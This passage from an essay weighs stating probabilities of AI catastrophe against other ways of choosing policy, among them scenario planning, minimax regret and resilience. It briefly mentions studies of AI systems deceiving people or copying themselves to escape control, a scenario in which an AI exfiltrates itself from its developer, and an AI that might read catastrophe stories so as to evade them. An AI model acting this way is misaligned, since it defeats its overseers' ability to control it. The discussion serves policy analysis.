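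Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asked whether the policies shouldn't also be worth having if the risk were high.

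Englander is right to object to the claim that restrictions would make things worse, because it is a prediction about extinction and needs the same kind of support that Narayanan and Kapoor demand from others. They could support it without a p(doom), for example by arguing that open AI models let more researchers look for dangerous flaws. The objection doesn't apply to their principle about freedom, which is a view about what governments owe their citizens and doesn't depend on how likely extinction is.

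The same principle can also support restricting AI companies. A company that builds a dangerous AI exposes billions of people to a risk that most of them never agreed to, and they might reasonably reject the company's belief that the risk is small. Liberals usually allow the state to stop one person from endangering another. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this applies only if the danger is real, but then the two sides are arguing about the evidence again.

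How much proof to require matters as much as who has to provide it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as deceiving people or copying itself. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's strength, not a probability. The main weakness was that the studies used artificial settings, so their results might not hold in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues think researchers may never be able to responsibly gather realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. If a government won't act without such evidence, people who want restrictions can't meet the burden of proof, however dangerous AI is. A company that had to prove its AI could never escape control would be in much the same position.

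Uuk and colleagues recommend continued investment in better tests rather than dismissal or short-term alarm. Gowers likewise wants as many people as possible to study the risk. This is good advice, but while the researchers work, the companies still have to either go ahead with building more powerful systems or hold back. Sunstein notes that American regulators were once officially advised to consider putting off a decision when they lacked data, and were also warned that delay has costs. Regulators usually can't calculate those costs without the data they are waiting for.

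### Where a default comes from

Not knowing a probability sometimes makes no difference to a decision. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the regulation is worth having. He also imagines a new technology that costs $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million, which a regulator shouldn't ban. In both cases the regulator knows enough about the limits of the range to decide. Someone who knows nothing about AI catastrophe knows no such limits, so they have no more reason to go ahead than to hold back.

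People who don't know how likely a catastrophe is still need a default. In a criminal court, a jury that can't tell whether the defendant is guilty must acquit. The rule exists because most of us think it is worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go, not because most defendants are innocent.

The law sets different defaults for different technologies. AEI, an American think tank, points out that drug developers have to show that their products meet acceptable safety standards. The European Union wrote the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and AEI traces the approach of the EU's AI Act partly to that tradition. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, a company may build what it likes until the government can justify stopping it. A legislature that treats AI like a drug will sometimes delay a harmless and useful system, while one that follows Narayanan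 and Kapoor will sometimes act too late. Legislators can't infer which mistake is worse from the fact that nobody knows p(doom). They have to decide how much they value freedom, the benefits of AI and protection from disaster, and they can defend that decision openly to the people it affects.

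## Does stating a number mislead people more than withholding it?

Voters need some idea of how worried experts are to judge decisions about AI risk. Stating a number makes readers less likely to misunderstand how probable an expert thinks a catastrophe is, but it may make them more likely to misjudge how good the expert's reasons are, for example by mistaking a hunch for a measurement.

### "More than 10%"

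In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the sentence that caused the stir: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction.

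The statement changed as journalists repeated it. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), keeps "more than" but omits the deadline. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) drops "more than" from the headline, and its summary adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that isn't in Hubinger's sentence. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post correctly but then describes it as a forecast for 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so the earlier deadline makes Hubinger sound more than twice as worried.

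A probability of "more than 10%" could be 11% or 90%, though most people would probably take it to mean a little over 10%.

News coverage also changed warnings that were given in words. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "If that happens then most people could die". Semafor shortened this to "Most people could die". It also quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, which could mean 2% or 40%. So Hubinger wouldn't have avoided misquotation by leaving out the number, and because he gave one, readers can check reports of what he said against it.

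It is hard to tell how Hubinger's estimate affected public opinion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, taken about a week after his post. Of those polled, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The poll doesn't show what caused these views. Those who answered "almost certain" are presumably much more pessimistic than Hubinger, so they can't simply have adopted his estimate. Because the options were words, we don't know what probability the 26% who called the risk moderate had in mind.

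People's reactions also depend on their politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This suggests that alarming figures don't frighten everyone who hears them, though conservatives may have heard much less about them.

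### The authority behind the percentage

Gold thinks the public will mistake Hubinger's figure for an expert estimate, and contrasts it with Covid forecasts, which epidemiologists could base on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and has nothing similar to work from. Gold accepts that technical people can use such probabilities to compare and revise their beliefs, but wants AI company staff to warn the public by explaining how things could go wrong, without giving a number. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says it rests on the speaker's reputation rather than data.

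A percentage does look like a measurement, but much of the authority of Hubinger's estimate came from his job as head of alignment science at Anthropic. If he had written only that AI could kill all humans, most readers would still have taken this for an expert's opinion, and they couldn't have known whether he meant 1% or 50%.

A better remedy is to say where the number comes from. Hubinger's "I personally think" partly did this, but he could have added that his number was a judgement with no accident statistics behind it, and that well-informed people disagree by a factor of a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* similarly asks forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each forecast, and argues that surveying many researchers and publishing only the totals misinforms people.

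Tim Harford objects that people also make forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to improve their reputations. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, advertised his successes heavily, though his method didn't work especially well. Louis XI of France wanted to execute his astrologer, but first asked the man to predict when he himself would die. The astrologer saved his own life by answering that he would die three days before the king.

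A forecaster of extinction can't advertise a correct forecast afterward, as Babson did, because nobody would be alive to read it, but can still get attention now. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The public seems quite alert to the possibility that such warnings are marketing. In the Politico poll, 26% of respondents thought this of AI leaders' warnings about human extinction, while about half thought the leaders believed what they said.

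People who withhold a number have motives too. A company head who says only that the risk is "not zero" sounds responsible without frightening investors. Harford's point is a good reason to ask why anyone is talking about extinction, but it applies about equally to people who state a number, describe the risk in words or decline to estimate it.

Harford and Shendruk also worry that p(doom) distracts people from other dangers. Shendruk mentions a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including one in which scammers used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Americans still seem to worry about such dangers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. One poll can't show whether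 they would have worried even more about misuse if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, a vivid story about extinction would probably distract them as much as a percentage would.

### An optimist at 15%

Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears, so everyone might as well drop the "charade of quantification". They strongly disagree with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which gives no probability, but they prefer its bluntness.

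Khan may have understood what 15% means and still disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether it is good news. She may have been comparing herself with people in AI who say 50% or 95%, while they were thinking of the risks that a government would normally tolerate.

If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor might have assumed that her p(doom) was near 0.015%, a thousandth of her actual figure, and never found out they were wrong. They could be bewildered by her answer only because she gave a number. The example does show that a percentage alone may not help a listener decide how worried to be, but a comparison would help. A 15% chance is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die, while 0.015% is close to the chance of tossing thirteen heads in a row.

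Axios describes a similar gap between AI companies, where a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and the public, who think of a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. If Hubinger meant what he wrote, the public understood him well enough, because a 10% credence that everyone will die is as alarming as it sounds. They would be wrong only if they thought he based the number on the kind of safety record an aircraft manufacturer has. Researchers who say "10%" only to mean that they don't know are misleading people and should say they don't know.

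### What people take "unlikely" to mean

The case for stating numbers depends largely on how vague words are. In his Astral Codex Ten essay defending such probabilities, Scott Alexander imagines a team of experts who report that humans are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050. The same phrase would apply to reaching Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by then, though a trip to Andromeda would need new physics. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and it would have to keep questioning the team to find out which they meant.

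Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found that even people who agree on the wording of an estimate don't agree on what it means. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When an official asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65:35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, having assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

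The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tries to prevent misunderstanding by defining its probability terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. Readers' answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they were given the definitions. Budescu and colleagues later found the same tendency in a study in 24 countries, but readers' answers were closer to the intended meanings when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

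*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested how 924 people interpreted the probability terms that American intelligence agencies use. Without help, participants' interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the numerical range appeared in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table of definitions, or a note that popped up when the reader pointed at the phrase, didn't help much. So it isn't enough for an expert to define "unlikely" separately from where the word is used.

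If readers interpret "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than intended, an expert who tries to avoid causing alarm by using the phrase for a 1% risk of extinction may frighten them more than "1%" would. The severity of extinction probably makes this worse, because Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious.

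Numbers can confuse people too, if it isn't clear what they refer to. In "A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow", Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. New York was the only city where most of them chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like tomorrow's. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.

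P(doom) has the same problem. *Stop talking about p(doom)* criticizes people for using the term while arguing about different questions, such as whether today's kind of AI can reach human-level ability or whether superintelligence will be hard to align. Shendruk lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25% for human extinction, although the 25% Amodei gave Axios was his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly". A speaker can prevent most of this confusion by naming the event and the deadline with every estimate.

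### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

An expert might be willing to give a range but fear that people will stop listening. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a single figure, for example for unemployment. Others read the figure with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain. The range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, but the verbal statement reduced it more.

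These results are encouraging for someone who wants to say "between 1% and 20%", but the experiments used fairly narrow ranges for present facts that statisticians know how to measure, such as how many people are out of work. Readers may be less forgiving of a forecast whose upper bound is twenty times its lower bound.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies of how people judge forecasts, with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who claimed certainty. Geoffrey Hinton's disclaimer about his 10% may therefore make people trust him somewhat less, and he might do better to give a range alongside the number instead.

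If Gold is right that no evidence supports the number, however, people should trust it less, and a presentation that preserves their trust helps mislead them. None of these experiments tested whether readers trusted a figure as much as the evidence warranted, which is harder to test for extinction than for unemployment.

Disagreement between experts may do more damage than any one expert's uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) reviewed experiments and found that telling people scientists disagree often had bad effects on their attitudes, while giving error ranges mostly did no harm. Published figures for p(doom) run from just above 0% to over 95%, so anyone who looks it up sees disagreement first, and one more expert declining to give a number won't remove it.

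### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate researchers had a similar argument in 2001. The IPCC had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions but declined to say how likely any of them was. It used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of this range was. If the experts didn't tell them, he argued, they would assign probabilities themselves, with less knowledge.

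Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that natural scientists can get probabilities from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but that nobody can do this for emissions because they depend on what societies choose to do. People who decline to give a p(doom) use much the same argument.

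Users did supply their own probabilities within months. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Wigley and Raper (2001) treated the scenarios as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again, and calculated a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9 °C. The panel had never meant the mix of high and low scenarios to show how likely each was.

The better-known misreading came later and involved RCP8.5, a high-emission pathway from a different set of scenarios that also had no probabilities. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, explain that researchers meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but that many experts, policymakers and journalists presented it as the likely one. The pathway leads to nearly 5 °C of warming and would require a fivefold increase in coal use. Hausfather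 and Peters estimated about 3 °C under the policies of the time. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario, arguing that it had closely matched total emissions up to then.

This partly supports Schneider. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four main pathways that assumed no climate policy, so people had another reason to treat it as the default outcome. A published probability might have corrected them, or they might have ignored it, as they ignored the authors' description of RCP8.5 as a high scenario.

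The parallel with AI is weaker here. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate researchers can describe a world in which nobody tries to limit the damage. This is hard to do for AI, because companies work on making their products do what users want even if they don't care about catastrophe, so there is no obvious AI scenario that people could mistake for business as usual.

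Schneider's other worry applies more strongly to AI, because the public doesn't have to invent probabilities when other people have already published them. Suppose five experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 80%, an average of about 23%. If the two least worried decline to give a number because they think there is too little evidence, the public sees an average of about 37%. If the two most worried keep quiet to avoid causing a panic, it sees about 4%. The second case is more realistic than it sounds if Coxon is right that executives express fears in private that they leave out of interviews.

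## How can a policy be chosen without a probability?

People who won't put a probability on AI catastrophe can still compare policies. A couple planning an outdoor wedding may hire a tent without checking the forecast, because the tent is cheap and rain would ruin the day. Planners have developed several methods for applying this idea to harder decisions, in which they work out how each policy would turn out in various futures and try to avoid saying how likely each future is.

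### Scenarios at Shell

The oil company Shell began using scenarios in the early 1970s. It had relied on forecasts that mostly extended past trends, and Pierre Wack, one of its planners, thought these failed just when managers needed them, because they missed sudden changes. His team separated what was already bound to happen from what was uncertain. Demand for oil was growing fast, and some large exporters already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing production. Nobody could tell when or how they would act on this. Shell's managers therefore worked through several stories about the coming years, including one in which the oil price jumped. In late 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Admirers of the method say Shell adapted faster than its competitors, though one success can't show how often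 scenario planning works.

Kees van der Heijden, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, described the method in *Scenarios: The Art of Strategic Conversation* (1996). Planners find out what worries the managers and pick the uncertainties that matter most to the business and lie outside its control. They write a handful of plausible stories in which these uncertainties turn out differently. Then they test the company's plan against each story and change the plan if it fails badly in any of them. They give the stories no probabilities because managers who know which story is most likely tend to plan for that one and forget the rest.

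The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has written five scenarios for advanced AI, which differ in how fast AI progresses and in whether a few organisations or many control its development (Wolf 2025, *Advanced AI Futures*). RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises in which participants act out an emergency caused by AI, led by a simulated National Security Advisor (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten such exercises with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Whatever the probability of a real pandemic of this kind, an exercise like this can expose a gap in a government's plans, such as a decision that no agency has the authority to make.

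AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends an easier test: writing down a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals for dealing with AGI fail this test. Someone who wants an international halt, for example, would have to write the scene in which a rival government lets inspectors into its data centres.

A handful of scenarios may not include one that resembles the real future. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios on two variables, neither of which is whether people keep control of AI. If each variable has two possible values, two variables give four combinations, three give eight, and ten give 1,024, far more than anyone could write up or act out.

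### Thousands of simulated futures

A computer can go through that many combinations, but only with a model of how the world works. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the British fleet needed weeks to get there. Some researchers at RAND simulated battles, and while the ships were at sea, sceptical colleagues challenged them to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what a model's insight was worth if nobody trusted its predictions.

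Robust decision making, which RAND developed later, is one answer. A model that can't show which future will happen may still show which plans fail under which assumptions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe running a model hundreds or thousands of times to find out how plans perform across plausible futures. Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* explains the method with flood walls. With some invented details, it works like this:

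1. List the policies, the goals and the unknowns. A city might compare three heights of wall, want to avoid both floods and wasted money, and not know how fast the sea will rise or how storms will change.
2. Simulate every policy in a large number of futures, each with a different combination of the unknowns.
3. Search the results for what the failures have in common. The middle wall might fail almost only when the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres and storms also get stronger.
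4. Revise the policy and test it again. The city could build the middle wall on foundations wide enough for a higher one, and raise it if the sea passes a certain level.

The revision is probably the most useful part, because it produces options that weren't on the original list. In 2000 David Robalino and Robert Lempert used an early version of the method to compare a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs. They chose 1,611 combinations of input values that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but led to greenhouse gas emissions that differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. The tax and the subsidy together performed well across these futures.

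Nobody seems to have done this for AI policy yet. In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (June 2026), Drescher knew of no one who had, and proposed software that would generate tens of thousands of futures for think tanks to test their plans against. Some recent work comes close. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* simulates how AI development, public harm and regulation affect one another. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI because working at a large scale would otherwise cost too much. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND look for policies that make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or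 2050, but they use argument rather than simulation.

Drescher sees no major obstacle to using a proven method in a new field, but building the model looks like a large one. Drescher's example is the board game Othello, in which a computer can test a strategy on billions of games and find the positions where it does badly. This works because the rules are known. Robalino and Lempert didn't know the rules of the economy, but they could at least require their model to reproduce fifty years of data. There is no record of how testing requirements or a halt affect the chance of losing control of an AI more capable than people. A modeller can treat that effect as one more unknown and try every value, but the results will then mainly repeat what the modeller assumed about whether testing works. Simulations may be more informative about narrower questions, such as how soon a country that kept training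 would overtake three that had stopped.

### Regret

Even after a good simulation, someone still has to choose between policies that do well in different futures. One way to choose is by regret. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any policy on the list would have had in that future. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage, whose axioms Bayesians use against people who decline to state a probability, proposed this rule in 1951.

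The table applies it to three AI policies in three futures. The losses are invented and include missed benefits. Regrets are in brackets.

| | Slow progress | Fast but controlled | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 (0) | 20 (12) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Testing and incident response | 5 (5) | 8 (0) | 60 (40) | 40 |
| A halt | 30 (30) | 25 (17) | 20 (0) | 30 |

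The halt has the smallest maximum regret. That regret is 30, and it occurs in the future with slow progress, where the halt causes a loss of 30 and having no new rules would have caused none.

Suppose the losses from losing control are lowered to 50 without new rules and 30 with testing, perhaps because you think people could contain some of the damage. The largest regrets become 30 for no new rules, 10 for testing and 30 for the halt, so the rule selects testing by a wide margin. Your view of how likely people are to lose control of AI hasn't changed, and the rule doesn't require you to have one.

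A Bayesian would need a probability to choose a policy. If the other two futures are equally likely, the halt has the lowest expected loss in the original table only when the chance of losing control is above about 34%. With the lower losses, that chance would have to be above about 68%. So someone who applies minimax regret to the original table supports the same policy as a Bayesian who puts the chance of losing control above about 34%, without having to defend a figure that high. They have to defend the losses instead, which are no easier to estimate than the probability.

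The choice of futures matters just as much. In a fourth future, a halt might let a careless rival take the lead, with losses of 70 without new rules, 50 with testing and 95 with a halt. The halt's largest regret would rise to 45 while testing's stayed at 40, so testing would become the preferred policy even with the original losses. Planners who left this future out of the table as implausible would be making a rough judgement of its probability, as Sunstein points out about threats that people dismiss as unrealistic.

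Even an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a subsidy to speed AI up is added to the original table. It gains 15 if progress is slow, but loses 20 if progress is fast but controlled and 120 if people lose control. Its largest regret is 100, so it ranks last of the four policies. But its gain under slow progress raises the halt's largest regret from 30 to 45, and testing, at 40, now ranks first. A lobbyist could therefore defeat the halt just by proposing the subsidy.

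Minimax regret avoids one problem with the principle of indifference. Dividing loss of control into a virus, a war and a slow takeover doesn't change the result if the losses are the same in each, because only the largest regret counts.

### How good is good enough?

People who use robust decision making often want a policy that is acceptable in many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso call this robust satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011). You first decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

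The answer can depend heavily on where you set the limit. If you can accept a loss of up to 30 in the original table, only the halt is good enough in all three futures. If you can accept only 10, testing is good enough in two futures, having no new rules is good enough in one, and the halt is good enough in none.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) look for a justification of robust satisficing and discuss two challenges to it. One is that it may seem sensible only because we implicitly assume probabilities. "The widest set of circumstances" sounds like an instruction to count futures, and counting them makes sense only if they are about equally likely. With a limit of 25, each policy in the table passes in two futures out of three. But if you divide loss of control into the virus, the war and the slow takeover, the halt passes in four futures out of five and the other policies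 in only two. Generating 10,000 futures by computer doesn't solve this, because the programmer's choices determine how many of them include a loss of control.

Mogensen and Thorstad also consider arguments for robust satisficing from decision theory and voting theory. In the comparison with voting, each future is treated as a voter who approves of every policy that would be good enough there. The policy with the most approvals wins, so one that is acceptable in nearly every future can beat one that is ideal in a single future and terrible in the rest. This makes the method attractive, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about probabilities. Elections give each person one vote because people have equal rights, and that reason doesn't apply to counting a far-fetched future as much as a likely one.

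The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for a policy that is merely good enough. With a limit of 60, testing and the halt both pass in every future, so a satisficer has no further reason to prefer either, although their losses differ greatly. Someone could instead look for the best policy and count robustness as one of its merits.

Satisficing makes most sense when small differences between outcomes can only be guessed at and one large difference matters enormously. This may be true of AI, since nobody can reliably tell a loss of 5 from a loss of 8 decades ahead, while survival and extinction are easy to tell apart. But if "good enough" means that humanity survives, there may be no policy that meets that standard in every plausible future, because a halt could fail too. You would then want to know how likely each policy is to fail.

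Thorstad considers whether methods like robust decision making are new standards for what makes a decision right. They are more convincing as procedures for making decisions, because even a Bayesian who has a p(doom) could use simulations to find the weak points in a plan and improve it before calculating its expected value.

### Policies for any level of risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies compatible with a range of risk estimates. They describe such policies in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Their general approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Their recommendations include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers,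 early-warning systems, and help for people who use AI to defend computer networks. They oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a single leak or mistake could then undo the protection.

Sarma and colleagues give a similar list, including technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Resilience also appeals to people who care mainly about competition. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be at the core of a competitive national AI strategy.

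Narayanan and Kapoor's test, that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, requires some forecasting. In the original table, if people were certain to keep control of AI, testing would be 5 units worse than no new rules when progress is slow and 12 units better when it is fast. Testing would therefore be worth having unless slow progress was more than about 71% likely. A policy that depends on this forecast still has an advantage over one that depends on p(doom), because people can watch how fast AI progresses and correct their forecasts every year.

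If the chance of losing control is 50% and the other two futures have a 25% chance each, the expected losses are 55 without new rules, about 33 with testing and about 24 with a halt. Testing is still far better than nothing, but worse than a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor's policies are therefore good first steps, but whether governments should do more depends on how high the risk is.

Resilience also requires survivors, so it can't help after extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to notice problems and correct them, but that is also a forecast they have to defend. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) also calls for more resilience, since even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to stop every failure, but accepts that prevention still comes first for existential risks.

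Some people would rather plan for the hardest case. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* points out that American policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the Arab uprisings and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult outcomes. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for a hard scenario often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. This is true of trained staff and emergency plans, but a halt to AI development would be a waste if AI turned out to be harmless. Sarma and colleagues also warn that comparing only the expense of preparing with the damage from a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution.

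A government could instead revise the policy, as the city did with its flood wall. It could require testing now and prepare a halt to begin only if it saw certain warning signs. Suppose the loss is 7 if progress is slow, 10 if it is fast but controlled, and 35 if people would otherwise lose control. The largest regret is then 15, half that of an immediate halt in the original table. But if AI escaped control without warning, the prepared halt would never begin. The loss might then be 62 and the regret 42, which would make an immediate halt the better choice again.

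People who want to halt now and people who would rather wait may disagree mainly about whether there will be a warning. Drescher is concerned that companies and governments have reasons to keep worrying developments secret, so a warning may appear only when it is already time to act. Companies and governments may also see the warning and do nothing. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed many milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that no single one changed policy dramatically.

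Several organisations would probably have to act at once, and Mengesha proposes a registry to help them do so. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as one in which an AI copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each scenario and what would make them act. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps. Participants might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they didn't follow their plan.

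A registry like this could help people who can't agree on a p(doom), because they can still agree on what to do if a particular event happens. They would only have to agree that the event is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

### Storytellers and insurers

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method that reintroduces probabilities, based on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. In one round, the government told insurers to imagine that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scattered radioactive material. The instructions gave the wind direction and the neighbourhoods affected. Nothing like this had ever happened, but each insurer had to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

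For AI, one team would write detailed stories of catastrophes. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely such an event is and how much it would cost. An agency would combine these estimates with lessons from real incidents, publish the result, and commission the next story. The terrorism exercise asks insurers mainly about losses, so estimating likelihood would be an addition, and probably the harder part.

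If underwriters expect a certain kind of attack once in 200 years and think it would cost $100 billion, the attack adds $500 million a year to their expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who relies on past events and only occasionally thinks of something new. If the analyst would notice a quarter of such risks, the analyst's estimate would on average include $125 million of that yearly loss and miss $375 million.

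The comparison assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they expected the attack three times too often, they would put the expected loss at $1.5 billion. An analyst who counted only a quarter of that would arrive at $375 million, much closer to the true $500 million. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people may be too anxious about the worst scenarios, so they want some people to write the stories and others to judge them. An underwriter can then read a terrifying story and decide that it will almost never happen.

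Separation should help, because a writer wants a gripping story. But to show how it corrects exaggerated fears, Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters make smaller errors about larger disasters. The opposite seems more likely, since larger disasters are rarer and leave less evidence. Detail may also mislead the underwriters, for example in a vivid story set on the subway. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters about a breakdown in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a breakdown. The second group gave the higher probability, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely.

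Carpenter and colleagues mention other limits. Their basic model treats disasters as independent, but real ones tend to come in clusters, for example when several attackers use the same new weakness. Criminals could learn from published stories, and an AI that wanted to escape control might read them and do something nobody had written about, so some stories would have to stay secret. They also don't want a government to impose the strictest possible rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

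Someone who objects only to p(doom) could accept the underwriters' figures, since each concerns a specific event and people can discuss the reasons for it one step at a time, but someone who thinks the evidence about AI warrants no credence at all would have to reject them. The figures wouldn't add up to a p(doom), because nobody can list every catastrophe. Underwriters are also poorly placed to judge extinction. They have good reason to estimate the chance of an attack on a city carefully, because their company may have to pay for the damage. A bad estimate of extinction would never cost them anything, because nobody could collect on the insurance, just as nobody could collect on a bet.

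## What do governments and AI companies use in place of one overall probability?

An insurer can decline to cover extinction, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and an AI company has to decide whether its next model is safe enough to release. Most governments and AI companies make these decisions without stating a p(doom).

### Official assessments

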